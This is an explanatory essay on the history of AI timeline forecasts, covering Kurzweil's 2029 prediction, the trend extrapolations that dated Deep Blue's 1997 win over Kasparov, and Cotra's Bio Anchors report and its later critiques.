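Kurzweil made the most detailed forecast. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he estimated the human brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection. The result, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, is 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023.

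Kurzweil had plotted 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century and found that the computing power available for a given price grew at an increasing rate. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He explained this with a simple model. He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys (V) is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W), and that people add to W at a rate proportional to V, because they use computers to design better ones. Both quantities then grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate keeps rising.

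The model has a variable for knowledge of how to make computers, but none for knowledge of how to make them think.

Kurzweil's growth rate did not keep rising. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he said that a dollar now bought 135 billion calculations per second. For $1,000 that comes to 1.35 × 10¹⁴, about 150 times less than he had expected for 2023. (He also mentioned a total gain since 1939 that implies a figure about four times higher, which would still leave hardware some 40 times short.)

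### From the hardware to 2029

Kurzweil has given 2029 as the date for human-level AI since 1999. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) and the 2001 essay together provide a schedule:

| Expected event | Date |
|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches the brain's computing power | By 2010 |
| A personal computer does the same | About 2020 |
| Scientists have effective software models of human intelligence | Mid-2020s |
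| A computer passes the Turing test | By the end of the 2020s |
| Tiny robots scan the brain from inside | About 2030 |

Unlike Moravec, Kurzweil stated plainly that enough hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition". His schedule leaves about nine years between the arrival of cheap hardware and a machine passing the Turing test.

In an essay on the website Edge, he also estimated that programmers' productivity had a doubling time of about six years, compared with one year for hardware. He drew on his forty years of writing software, saying that his teams of three or four people could do in a few months what a dozen or more had needed at least a year to do 25 years earlier. If "a few" means three, that is a gain of roughly 12 to 16 times. This is reasonably consistent with his estimate, since doubling every six years for 25 years gives a factor of 18.

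This rate is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's forecast of 2029. Between 2001 and 2029, productivity would double fewer than five times and end up about 25 times higher, while hardware, doubling every year, would improve about 270 million times. At this rate, software would take 168 years to improve that much. Nobody knows whether it must, but Kurzweil had no estimate of how much better software had to become, so the six-year figure can't produce a date. Like Turing's thousand digits a day, it also measures how quickly programmers write software they already understand.

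### Scanning the brain for the design

Kurzweil answered that programmers could copy the brain's methods instead of inventing the software themselves. In 2001 he described several ways to discover those methods. Researchers could freeze a brain shortly before or after death and image it one thin slice at a time, or they could improve the scanners that work from outside the skull. The best way, in his view, would be to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries to record every connection at close range. He expected this to be possible by about 2030, which was about a year after his forecast date for machines matching human abilities and so too late to help meet it.

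Kurzweil argued that the brain's design was small enough to understand. The human genome holds about a billion bytes, or perhaps 100 million without its repetitions. He compared the smaller figure to the size of Microsoft Word. The genome covers only the brain's initial design, and he estimated that experience then makes the brain more than ten million times as complex. His best example was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had modeled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing and turned them into software that could pick out one speaker against background noise. In an interview quoted by Econlib (2005), Kurzweil counted models of a couple dozen regions, including the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons. Several hundred regions remained to be modeled, but he said that the resolution of scanners was doubling every year.

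Better brain scans produce more data, but somebody still has to work out what the data mean. Kurzweil liked to compare brain scanning to the sequencing of the human genome, which critics had expected to take thousands of years but which was finished slightly ahead of schedule. The comparison also weakens his case, because biologists who had the whole sequence still didn't know what much of it does.

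Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made this objection in 2011. *The Pace Of Progress* (The Dish, 2011) quotes their argument that research faces a "complexity brake", in which the brain gets harder to understand as scientists look closer and find more variation. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen thought that only a massive acceleration of brain science could provide the understanding by 2045. Another AI Impacts review, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, noted that the book describes progress in understanding the brain as exponential but never converts it into years or compares it with hardware. This matters because even exponential progress can be too slow if there is far enough to go.

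One way around the objection would be to copy a brain so exactly that nobody needs to understand it as a whole. Muehlhauser thought the date of such an emulation might be easier to predict, because it seemed to depend mostly on engineering. But by 2013 nobody had managed it even for the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists had published the wiring diagram of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986, which gave them something like the scan Kurzweil wanted, but they still could not turn it into a working copy.

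### Where the know-how came from

Developers built the systems that made AI so capable in the 2020s by writing fairly short programs that learn and training them on enormous amounts of text. They relied little on brain scans, and nobody wrote out the systems' abilities by hand. As late as 2013, economists still assumed that a computer could do only what a programmer could express as rules. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), by a former researcher at Epoch AI, uses this assumption as an example of a forecast that learning systems overturned. Language models perform many tasks even though no person understands the computations inside them.

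Turing came closest to this in 1950. He expected a machine's teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He also saw that teaching with rewards and punishments alone would be slow, because their number limits how much a pupil can learn from them, so he wanted to teach through language as well. Developers now train models on text first and use rewards afterward. But Turing underestimated how much teaching a machine would need. Ege Erdil estimates that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much, and GPT-4 still wasn't human-level AI.

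Kurzweil also mentioned the method that succeeded. In the 2001 essay he predicted that computers would understand what they read by the 2010s, and that people could then have them read all of the world's literature. He specialized in pattern recognition and had worked for years with systems that learn, including neural networks. Even so, he called copying the brain "the most compelling scenario" and built his schedule around it. This suggests that knowing the possible methods does little to help a forecaster choose a date.

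### The dates in late 2026

Vinge's range runs for another four years, and Kurzweil's date is three years away. Kurzweil recalled in 2024 that attendees at a Stanford conference about his prediction had estimated, on average, that it would take a hundred years, which now looks much less accurate than his date.

Kurzweil has repeated his forecast with little change. In an interview for *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013), he gave 2029 as the date for an artificial brain and said that hardware and software were both progressing exponentially. In the Science Friday interview, he kept 2029 but thought that human-level AI would probably come sooner. In an email to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, published in Marcus (2024), he defined human-level AI as AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can. He added that matching the best human poets is a higher bar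 and might take longer.

Kurzweil's account of his reasoning has changed more than his date. In 2024 he said he had expected human abilities to require about a trillion calculations per second, which is 20,000 times less than his figure from 2001. He may have misspoken. At one doubling a year, hardware takes about 14 years to improve by a factor of 20,000, so the two figures can't both produce a date of 2029 from hardware growth. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the year, but hardware will have improved more slowly than he predicted and the know-how will have come mainly from a source other than the one he predicted.

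Erdil tried to estimate the remaining know-how directly. In March 2025 he judged that AI developers already had as much computing power as a brain uses, both for running a system and for training it, and enough data for most tasks. They lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He supposed that finding one would take between 10³⁰ FLOP, an upper estimate of the computation already used on AI, and 10⁴⁵ FLOP, an upper limit for what evolution could have used. He treated every order of magnitude in that range as equally likely. A thousandfold increase in computation by 2030 would cover 3 of the 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halved this because the model might be wrong, then said that the true chance should be significantly higher than 10%, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. Because his range is so wide, the answer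 depends mostly on his decision to spread the probability evenly across it.

Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor is also still open. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. In October 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of an AI passing under those rules before 2030 at 85%, in response to Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

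## Computer chess: a milestone that a trend line dated correctly

In 1990 Kurzweil expected a computer to be world chess champion by 2000, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. In 1986 David Levy, a chess master who wrote about computer chess, extended a graph of programs' ratings and got 1994 for the same milestone. Both forecasts followed a trend and came within three years of the match, which makes chess the best evidence that trend extrapolation can date a milestone in AI.

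### One scale for people and programs

The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each chess player a number and adjusts it according to the player's results. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player should on average score this share of the points, with a draw counting as half:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Chess players with equal ratings are expected to score 50% against each other. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent is expected to score 76%, and a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score 91%. An average tournament player has a rating of about 1500. Programs that play rated opponents get ratings in the same way, so one graph can show the ratings of both the programs and the champion they have to beat.

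Moravec put the chess ratings of the best programs at about 800 in 1956 and over 2700 in 1997, an average gain of 46 points a year. He attributed the gain mainly to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences machines could explore, and also to a few good ideas.

Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), who built Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, explained in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* how greater speed raised a chess program's rating. A program examines its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on, then scores the final positions and works backward to the best choice. Looking one half-move further (one more move by one side) multiplies the number of positions by about 38, or by about six if the program skips lines that can't affect its choice. Programmers found in the 1970s that each extra half-move added about 200 rating points.

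By this rule, examining ten million times as many positions would let a program search nine half-moves deeper, adding 1,800 of the 1,900 points on Moravec's graph. The rule also explains why the graph was nearly straight. When computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months, a sixfold gain takes four or five years, so exponential growth in hardware adds a roughly constant number of points each year.

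The milestones that Hsu and colleagues listed lie close to such a line. The best program reached 2000 in 1979, 2200 in 1983 and 2552 in 1990, a gain of about 50 points a year. They put Kasparov's record rating at about 2900, which a program improving at the same pace would reach seven years later, in 1997. Getting the exact year right was partly luck. Levy's line, drawn through ratings from 1967 to 1985, gave a date three years earlier. Deep Blue also won its match by only 3½ points to 2½, so a different result in one game could have delayed the milestone.

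Hsu and colleagues based their own forecast on speed. They planned a machine that would examine a billion positions a second, more than a thousand times as many as Deep Thought, and calculated that it would play at a rating of 3400. They thought that with other improvements it would beat the champion "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov conceded that such a machine might beat most grandmasters, but "not Karpov and me!"

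Deep Blue arrived five years after that date with a fifth of the planned speed. It was still about 270 times faster than Deep Thought. The 200-point rule implied a rating near 3200, yet Deep Blue only narrowly beat a player rated about 300 points lower. The builders had misjudged both how soon they would reach the planned speed and how much extra speed would improve the machine's play. Levy didn't have to estimate either, because he extended the trend in the ratings themselves.

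### The 1989 survey

Levy asked 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship when a program would be able to beat the human world champion. One chose 1997, thirteen chose earlier years, from 1992 to 1995, and one said never. The other twenty-eight chose later years, from 1998 to 2056, and eleven of them chose 2010 or later.

The median of these answers was as good a forecast as either trend line. It looked to be about 2000, according to *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an online discussion of the survey. Kurzweil's *Chronology*, the timeline from his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, also listed a computer as world champion under the year 2000. Muehlhauser's essay for MIRI therefore draws too strong a contrast when it calls the survey answers inaccurately pessimistic and says Kurzweil's extrapolation got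 almost precisely the right year. However, a forecaster who had picked one expert at random, instead of using the median, could have done much worse.

| Forecaster | Made in | Method | Date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | Judgment | By 1967 | 30 years early |
| David Levy | 1986 | Trend in ratings | 1994 | 3 years early |
| David Levy | 1989 | Judgment | 2014 | 17 years late |
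| Survey median | 1989 | Judgment | About 2000 | 3 years late |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | Trend | 2000 | 3 years late |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | Trend in speed | Perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
| Robert Hyatt | 1993 | Judgment | 2010 to 2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

Simon, one of the founders of AI, had no trend to extend in 1957 when he promised a computer chess champion within ten years, as Norvig (2011) recalls in *The Machine Age*. According to Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, Levy wrote in the early 1970s that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, but he had changed his mind by 1979. The date from his graph was then 1994, but three years later he answered 2014 in his own survey.

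Hyatt, who wrote the champion program Cray Blitz, predicted 2000 in the survey, but in 1993, four years before the event, he pushed his date at least ten years later. He had spent a couple of years trying to get his program to tell whether an isolated passed pawn, which has no enemy pawns in its way but no neighboring pawns to defend it, would win the game or be lost, and it couldn't. He concluded that programs already searched deeply enough and that the missing chess knowledge would take much longer. Hyatt understood the obstacle better than almost anyone, but this made his forecast worse, because the line on Levy's graph already reflected how quickly programmers had overcome earlier obstacles.

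### Separating hardware from know-how

In early 2003 Kasparov drew a match with another program, Deep Junior. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Panel session amending Moore's law for embedded* (2004) describes it as 10,000 lines of code on a server running 15 billion instructions per second. The essay for MIRI puts Deep Blue at about 1.5 trillion, a hundred times more, and Moravec's figure was twice as high. At one doubling every 18 months, hardware takes ten years to improve a hundredfold, so six years of better programming had made up for about ten years of hardware improvement. The comparison is rough because six games give little evidence of a program's exact strength and most of Deep Blue's power came from chips that could only play chess.

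*Sustaining the Exponential Growth of Embedded DSP Capability* (Shaw and Richards, 2004), the engineering paper that made the comparison, classed improvements in hardware as predictable and improvements in algorithms as unpredictable. Later tests show how much algorithms could achieve. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) reduced the computation available to Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, until its rating fell to Kasparov's. Hippke concluded that an ordinary home computer of 1997 could have played at that level with the right program. The programs actually available for home computers reached that level around 2006.

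The hardware may have been fast enough much earlier. In Hippke's measurements, Stockfish 8 matched Kasparov when it examined between 68,000 and 137,000 positions per move. On a 386, a common type of home computer in 1989, it can examine about 1,000 positions a second, or about 180,000 in the three minutes or so that serious matches allow per move. Hippke warns that matching speeds to years could be off by a factor of a few for old machines, but two other tests also point to the 1980s.

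Meloni found in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* that Stockfish 13 needed fewer than 100,000 positions per move to equal a program rated 2830. Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025) describes a match between Stockfish 17.1, slowed to the equivalent of 50 positions a second, and an older program of about champion strength. Stockfish scored 36 points out of 100, which corresponds to being 100 Elo points weaker. At 100 positions a second, it won the match and performed at a rating of about 2900. The tester, who writes as EvilNalu, estimated that a 386 processor could manage 350 positions a second. Deep Blue had examined 200 million a second.

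Counting positions exaggerates the gain, because modern programs do more work on each one. Meloni's other program, Lc0, plays above 2200 while examining a single position per move, but evaluates it with a large neural network. Memory is another obstacle, since Stockfish 17.1 also contains a neural network, which EvilNalu thought would not fit on the oldest machines. Even so, a 386 ran at roughly 10 million instructions per second, about five orders of magnitude less than Deep Blue. If a 386 could have beaten Kasparov with the right program, the hardware was sufficient at least eight years before the milestone, and even earlier for anyone with a supercomputer. McCarthy's suspicion that old computers were fast enough for human-level AI looks quite plausible for chess.

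*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) also reports the reverse test, in which Rebel 6, a strong program from the mid-1990s, ran on a modern computer about 200 times faster than the one it was rated on. It played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and lost the rest. Hippke estimated that the faster hardware had raised Rebel's rating from 2415 to 2689. The gap between Rebel on its old computer and Stockfish on a new one was 1,215 points, so hardware alone closed 23% of it. On these figures, Kasparov would have been stronger than Rebel on a computer from 2020 but weaker than Stockfish on one from 1989.

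Hardware's share of the progress in computer chess depends on the period. When Hippke compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021, faster hardware closed about half of the gap between them. Extra speed adds fewer rating points the faster a program already runs, so better programs account for more of the progress over longer periods.

These results are compatible with Moravec's graph, where speed explains almost the entire climb to 1997, because the graph shows how builders actually reached the champion's level. They relied on speed because nobody yet knew how to write Stockfish, and they probably couldn't have learned how on a 386. Stockfish's developers test each change to the program by playing thousands of fast games, as Hippke notes, and this takes far more computation than playing one match. This supports Shulman's suggestion that know-how follows hardware, though it doesn't show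 how closely.

### Why the extrapolation worked

Muehlhauser set two conditions for using a trend to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Progress on a measure must be regular enough to extrapolate, and some level on that measure must reliably indicate human-level AI. Chess ratings came close to meeting both conditions for the narrower goal of beating the world champion. Forecasters could look up Kasparov's rating, which was on the same scale as the programs' ratings.

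The ratings also reflected know-how. In 1986 Hsu and his fellow students began building a machine called ChipTest from scrounged parts worth no more than $1,000. A year later it beat Cray Blitz, which ran on a supercomputer, partly because Hsu's chip generated moves much faster and partly because the students had programmed the machine to look further ahead in critical lines. It would be hard to separate the effects of hardware and know-how, but a forecaster using ratings didn't have to. The hardware might have been sufficient to beat Kasparov years before a machine did, but that didn't matter to a forecaster using ratings either. A forecaster who knew the least computing power needed to beat him, and predicted the win for when computers would have it, would have been at least eight years too early.

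The trend also depended on continued funding. Moravec points out that the prestige of chess attracted large computer companies during decades when most AI researchers worked on cheap machines. If IBM had lost interest, the milestone might not have come until home computers reached the champion's level, about nine years later.

Human-level AI has no equivalent of the Elo scale. It covers virtually any cognitive task, and a system can be far better than people at one task and useless at another, so its overall score depends on which tasks testers include and how much weight they give each one. Some researchers use the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, as a common scale, but nobody can look up the length that would amount to human-level AI as Levy could look up Kasparov's rating. Kurzweil's 1990 timeline reflects this difference. It gives a single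 year for a computer beating the world chess champion, but a fifty-year range, from 2020 to 2070, for a computer passing the Turing test, which he took to indicate human-level intelligence.

Measures of performance include know-how, and that advantage does carry over. Forecasters who graph what AI systems can do don't have to estimate know-how separately, as they would if they graphed only computing power. But they still have to choose the right performance to measure. People in the West had long regarded chess as the supreme test of intellect, so someone in 1990 could have treated the champion's rating as the threshold for human-level AI, extended the line perfectly, and wrongly expected human-level AI in 1997.

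## The Bio Anchors report of 2020

Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors. She used the brain and its evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a very capable AI system, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had based their dates on the computing power needed to run a mind. She then forecast when a developer would be able to afford that much computation, and got a median date of about 2050. Because Cotra published her inputs and calculations, later writers could check which inputs were wrong.

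Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), which she defined by its effects. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, she meant a single trained model that, once many copies were running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She gave the example of growth in the world economy rising from about 3% a year to about 30%. Human-level AI would probably qualify, but TAI might come first, because a system could transform the economy while failing at some cognitive tasks that people can do.

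In terms of the three-factor argument, Cotra estimated what R, the computing power required, would be with the knowledge of 2020. She then forecast how fast R would fall and how fast H, the computing power available, would rise.

### From one lifetime to all of evolution

Cotra's lowest estimate treats growing up as a training run. She put the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the figure that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, and at that rate the brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. AI systems learned much less efficiently than people. GPT-3 had trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft II, had 10,000 lifetimes of experience. To allow for this and other disadvantages, Cotra multiplied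 the estimate by about 1,000, a figure she called somewhat arbitrary.

Her highest estimate covers all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons appeared. Most of those animals were tiny, so she used nematodes, a group of small worms, as the typical ancestor. About 10²¹ of them are alive at any time. If each performs 10,000 FLOP per second, together they perform 10²⁵, slightly more than all living people do. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since nervous systems evolved, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

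Cotra gave most of her weight to estimates between these extremes, which start from the size of the AI model. She assumed that it would need about ten times the brain's computing power, or 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience, because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. From the proportions of existing neural networks, she worked out that a network this large would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. GPT-3 had about 1,700 times fewer. The cost of training is then:

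training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Larger networks need more examples. In Cotra's formula, the number of examples rises slightly more slowly than the number of parameters, but assuming one example per parameter gives similar results.

Cotra was most uncertain about the seconds per example, which she called the effective horizon length. It measures how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but one that has to learn how to pick up new skills over several months might need months of experience for each example. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so she divided the range into short, medium and long horizons.

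An example in the middle of the medium range lasts about 30,000 seconds, or a little over eight hours. Multiplying 10¹⁶ by 3 × 10⁴ and by 3 × 10¹⁴ gives about 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra's median for this range was 3 × 10³⁴.

Another estimate keeps the long horizon but replaces the number of parameters with 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution found the brain by searching among compact genomes, and that researchers might find a similar shortcut.

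The medians below come from Epoch AI's summary and the weights from Cotra's report.

| Estimate | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person's learning, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as bytes in the genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
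| Long horizon | Examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | – | 10% |

### How Cotra chose the weights

Cotra chose the weights by judgment and gave reasons for each. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. She argued that if that amount, or a few orders of magnitude more, were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷. These changes removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime estimate and made her trust that estimate less.

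Cotra argued similarly against the genome estimate. If it were right, training a model to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does would have cost only about $2.25 million, yet nobody had done it. She regarded the long-horizon estimate as a cautious default and gave an 80% chance that that much computation or less would be enough. She gave a 10% chance that even evolution's computation would fall short, and assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century.

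Cotra's weighted median requirement is close to 10³⁵ FLOP, within the range of the medium-horizon estimate. Training GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ FLOP, so developers in 2020 were about 12 orders of magnitude short. The uncertainty is enormous, since the evolution median is nine orders of magnitude above the short-horizon median.

### From computation to a date

For the second half of the forecast, Cotra extended three trends from 2025 to 2100. Epoch AI summarizes her assumptions:

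- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. Cotra expected a faster increase before 2025.
- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude.
- Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the estimate in question.

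To get a probability for a given year, she compared the computation a developer could afford that year with her distribution of requirements. Suppose that in some year a developer can afford 10³² FLOP, and that algorithms have become 1,000 times more efficient since 2020. The developer can then train any system that would have needed up to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods. About half of her distribution lies below that, so the probability for that year is about 50%.

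Repeating this for every year gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

We can roughly reproduce the date by multiplying three annual growth factors: 1.41 for spending, 1.32 for computation per dollar, and about 1.3 for algorithmic efficiency. Their product is about 2.4, and at that rate, growing by 12 orders of magnitude takes 31 years, from 2020 to 2051. The close match is partly luck, because this calculation leaves out the faster spending growth before 2025 and the limits on each trend.

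### The growth rates

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Scott Alexander (2026) compared the forecast with what had happened six years later. He used effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. By his figures, Cotra forecast that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra had assumed would improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.3 a year, when the measured rate was about 3.

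If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, crossing 12 orders of magnitude takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(g) years. Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 shows that the forecast allowed for growth of about 2.8 times a year in computation itself, compared with an actual 3.6. (That the forecast total and the actual growth in computation are both 3.6 is a coincidence.) We can then correct the inputs one at a time:

| Inputs | Growth per year | Years to cross 12 orders of magnitude |
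|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6 | 22 |
| Actual computation, forecast algorithms | 4.7 | 18 |
| Forecast computation, actual algorithms | 8.3 | 13 |
| Both actual | 10.7 | 12 |

Correcting the algorithms alone saves more than eight years, and correcting the computation alone saves fewer than four.

In a passage that Alexander quotes, Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and that, of her four main inputs, this was the one she had "spent the least time thinking about." Her main source was a 2020 study of image classification programs, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years because she reasoned that researchers could aim directly at an image classification score but not at a transformative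 system that didn't yet exist.

That adjustment accounts for less than half of the error. If she had used the study's own rate, the wait would have fallen from 22 years to 18, but the actual rate shortens it to 13. Alexander blames the choice of task, because algorithms improve at very different rates on easy and hard problems.

His comparison also makes Cotra's long-run forecast of computation look more accurate than it was. A wait of 22 years from 2020 ends in 2042, ten years before her median, because 3.6 times a year is faster than the rates she assumed after 2025. She assumed that computation would then grow only 1.9 times a year, but in November 2026 Epoch AI reported fivefold annual growth. Since 2025, then, her error about computation has been at least as large as her error about algorithms. She expected the growth in developers' spending to slow after a few years of rapid increases,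 but so far it hasn't.

### Davidson's model and Crox's corrections

In 2023 Open Philanthropy published a successor to Bio Anchors by Tom Davidson, who also worked there. Davidson forecast when AI could readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional, which is close to human-level AI. He added a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of AI research and speed up further progress. Alexander writes that this loop moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Davidson treated all algorithmic progress as a multiplier on computation, so that one FLOP with the software of 2025 might be worth ten with the software of 2020. He also assumed that developers would reach this kind of AI by improving and scaling up existing methods, without a new paradigm.

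In 2025 John Crox put newer numbers for growth rates and the computation required into Davidson's model and got a date of about 2030. The change in the computation required made the larger difference, but Alexander credits the result to the corrected growth rates and concludes that they explain why the Bio Anchors forecast was too late.

Crox found that effective compute grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year in Davidson's original model, compared with about 12 in Epoch AI's data. Alexander's figures differ somewhat, but the gap is large in both. Correcting the growth rates moved the model's forecast for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

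To revise the requirement, Crox estimated that the systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research, a figure chosen from a plausible range of 1% to 10%. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting from about 10²⁷ effective FLOP for the systems of 2024, Crox got a requirement of 2 × 10³², down from Davidson's 10³⁶. This change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032.

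With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Crox then allowed for growth to slow and worked out three scenarios, with full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035. The mean across the possibilities was 2030. The 2026 scenario will almost certainly not happen, since only a few weeks of the year remain, but the other two are still possible.

The growth rates are measured, though uncertain. The 2.5% is a judgment that Crox found hard to support with data, and the six orders of magnitude are Davidson's judgment. Correcting only the growth rates gives a date in the mid-2030s, so the corrected model's agreement with the forecasts common by 2025 is weaker evidence for the model than it looks.

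### Yudkowsky's objection

In much of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky criticized Bio Anchors, arguing that estimates of this kind describe methods that nobody will end up using. He recalled that in the mid-2000s somebody had used the amount of computation evolution performed to estimate how much AI would need. Developers later trained neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce errors and takes far less computation than evolving a mind by trial and error. Nobody in 2006 could have known that developers would adopt gradient descent, but Yudkowsky thought it was already clear that people would find a method that needed less computation than evolution. He expected the same to happen to Cotra's estimate, and called her numbers "wildly inapplicable" to whatever method would first produce human-level AI.

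Cotra's allowance for algorithmic progress doesn't fully answer this, because it assumes that new ideas steadily reduce the computation required. Alexander compares Yudkowsky's position to the history of flight. Nobody could build an airplane in 1900, whatever they spent, but by 1920 many people could. A steady reduction in the resources required doesn't describe that change well.

So far, progress has looked more like a reduction in the computation that existing methods need than like a new paradigm. Developers still train large neural networks by gradient descent, and more computation still improves them in fairly regular ways. The biggest change came in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before they answer. Alexander doesn't think this was the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. That is a matter of judgment, since reasoning models quickly became much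 better at long tasks, and Cotra's forecast had no input for the computation a model uses while reasoning.

Yudkowsky also suspected that if developers enlarged GPT-3's exact design to Cotra's brain-sized network and trained it with the methods of the time, it would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Nobody has run that experiment. The best models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-3, but their developers changed the training methods as well as the scale. Still, progress since 2021 makes his prediction look too pessimistic about what this family of methods could do.

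Yudkowsky's view of the date has done better. He thought human-level AI could come soon if existing methods worked well enough, and that if they would only pay off in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Either way, he thought 2050 was too late for a median estimate. Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, notes that Yudkowsky offered few numbers of his own, apart from a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030. His argument doesn't produce a date, but it does show that Cotra's estimate was more likely to be too late than too early, and current forecasts have moved earlier.

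The median of 2050 was exactly thirty years away, the interval Charles Platt had mocked in the remark Vinge quoted. Yudkowsky also suspected that Cotra's adjustable inputs had allowed the model to produce that interval. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how to adjust the rate of algorithmic progress. But she had only one recent study to start from, and its unadjusted rate would still have given a date well after 2030. Poor data therefore explain most of the error, even if she had no preferred date.

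### A bound or a central estimate

Karnofsky's main reply was that Yudkowsky had misread the report's purpose. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses critics had raised but still found the method useful. He argued that it gives a soft upper limit on the date, as he had said hardware estimates do in general. A new paradigm would make the date earlier, so the date would still fall within that limit.

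Cotra made the same argument in the report, but she recommended reading her result as a rough central estimate rather than purely as a bound. She noted that methods that need less compute might be found, which should make her dates too late. She also expected delays from causes such as a lack of suitable data or the need for testing and regulatory approval, which would make them too early. She thought these considerations roughly cancelled out.

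The choice of reading affects how the forecast should be judged. If transformative AI arrives in 2031, a soft upper limit in the 2050s will have been correct. A central estimate that gave such an early date a probability of about 10% will look poor, though a single unlikely outcome can't prove it wrong. Karnofsky's reading is easier to defend but makes the report less informative. Someone deciding in 2020 how urgently to prepare needed to know how likely transformative AI was within ten or fifteen years, and an upper limit gives little information about that.

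Karnofsky thought most people dismissed transformative AI as nowhere close, and he used the report mainly to persuade them to take a date within a few decades seriously. He added that if people expected AI sooner on other grounds, the report gave them no reason to change their minds. For readers who had never considered the possibility, a median of 2050 was an improvement, even if it was probably too late. His own median was about 2060.

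In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 to about 35%. She said the changes came more from further thought and conversation than from events.

### How much depended on a few inputs

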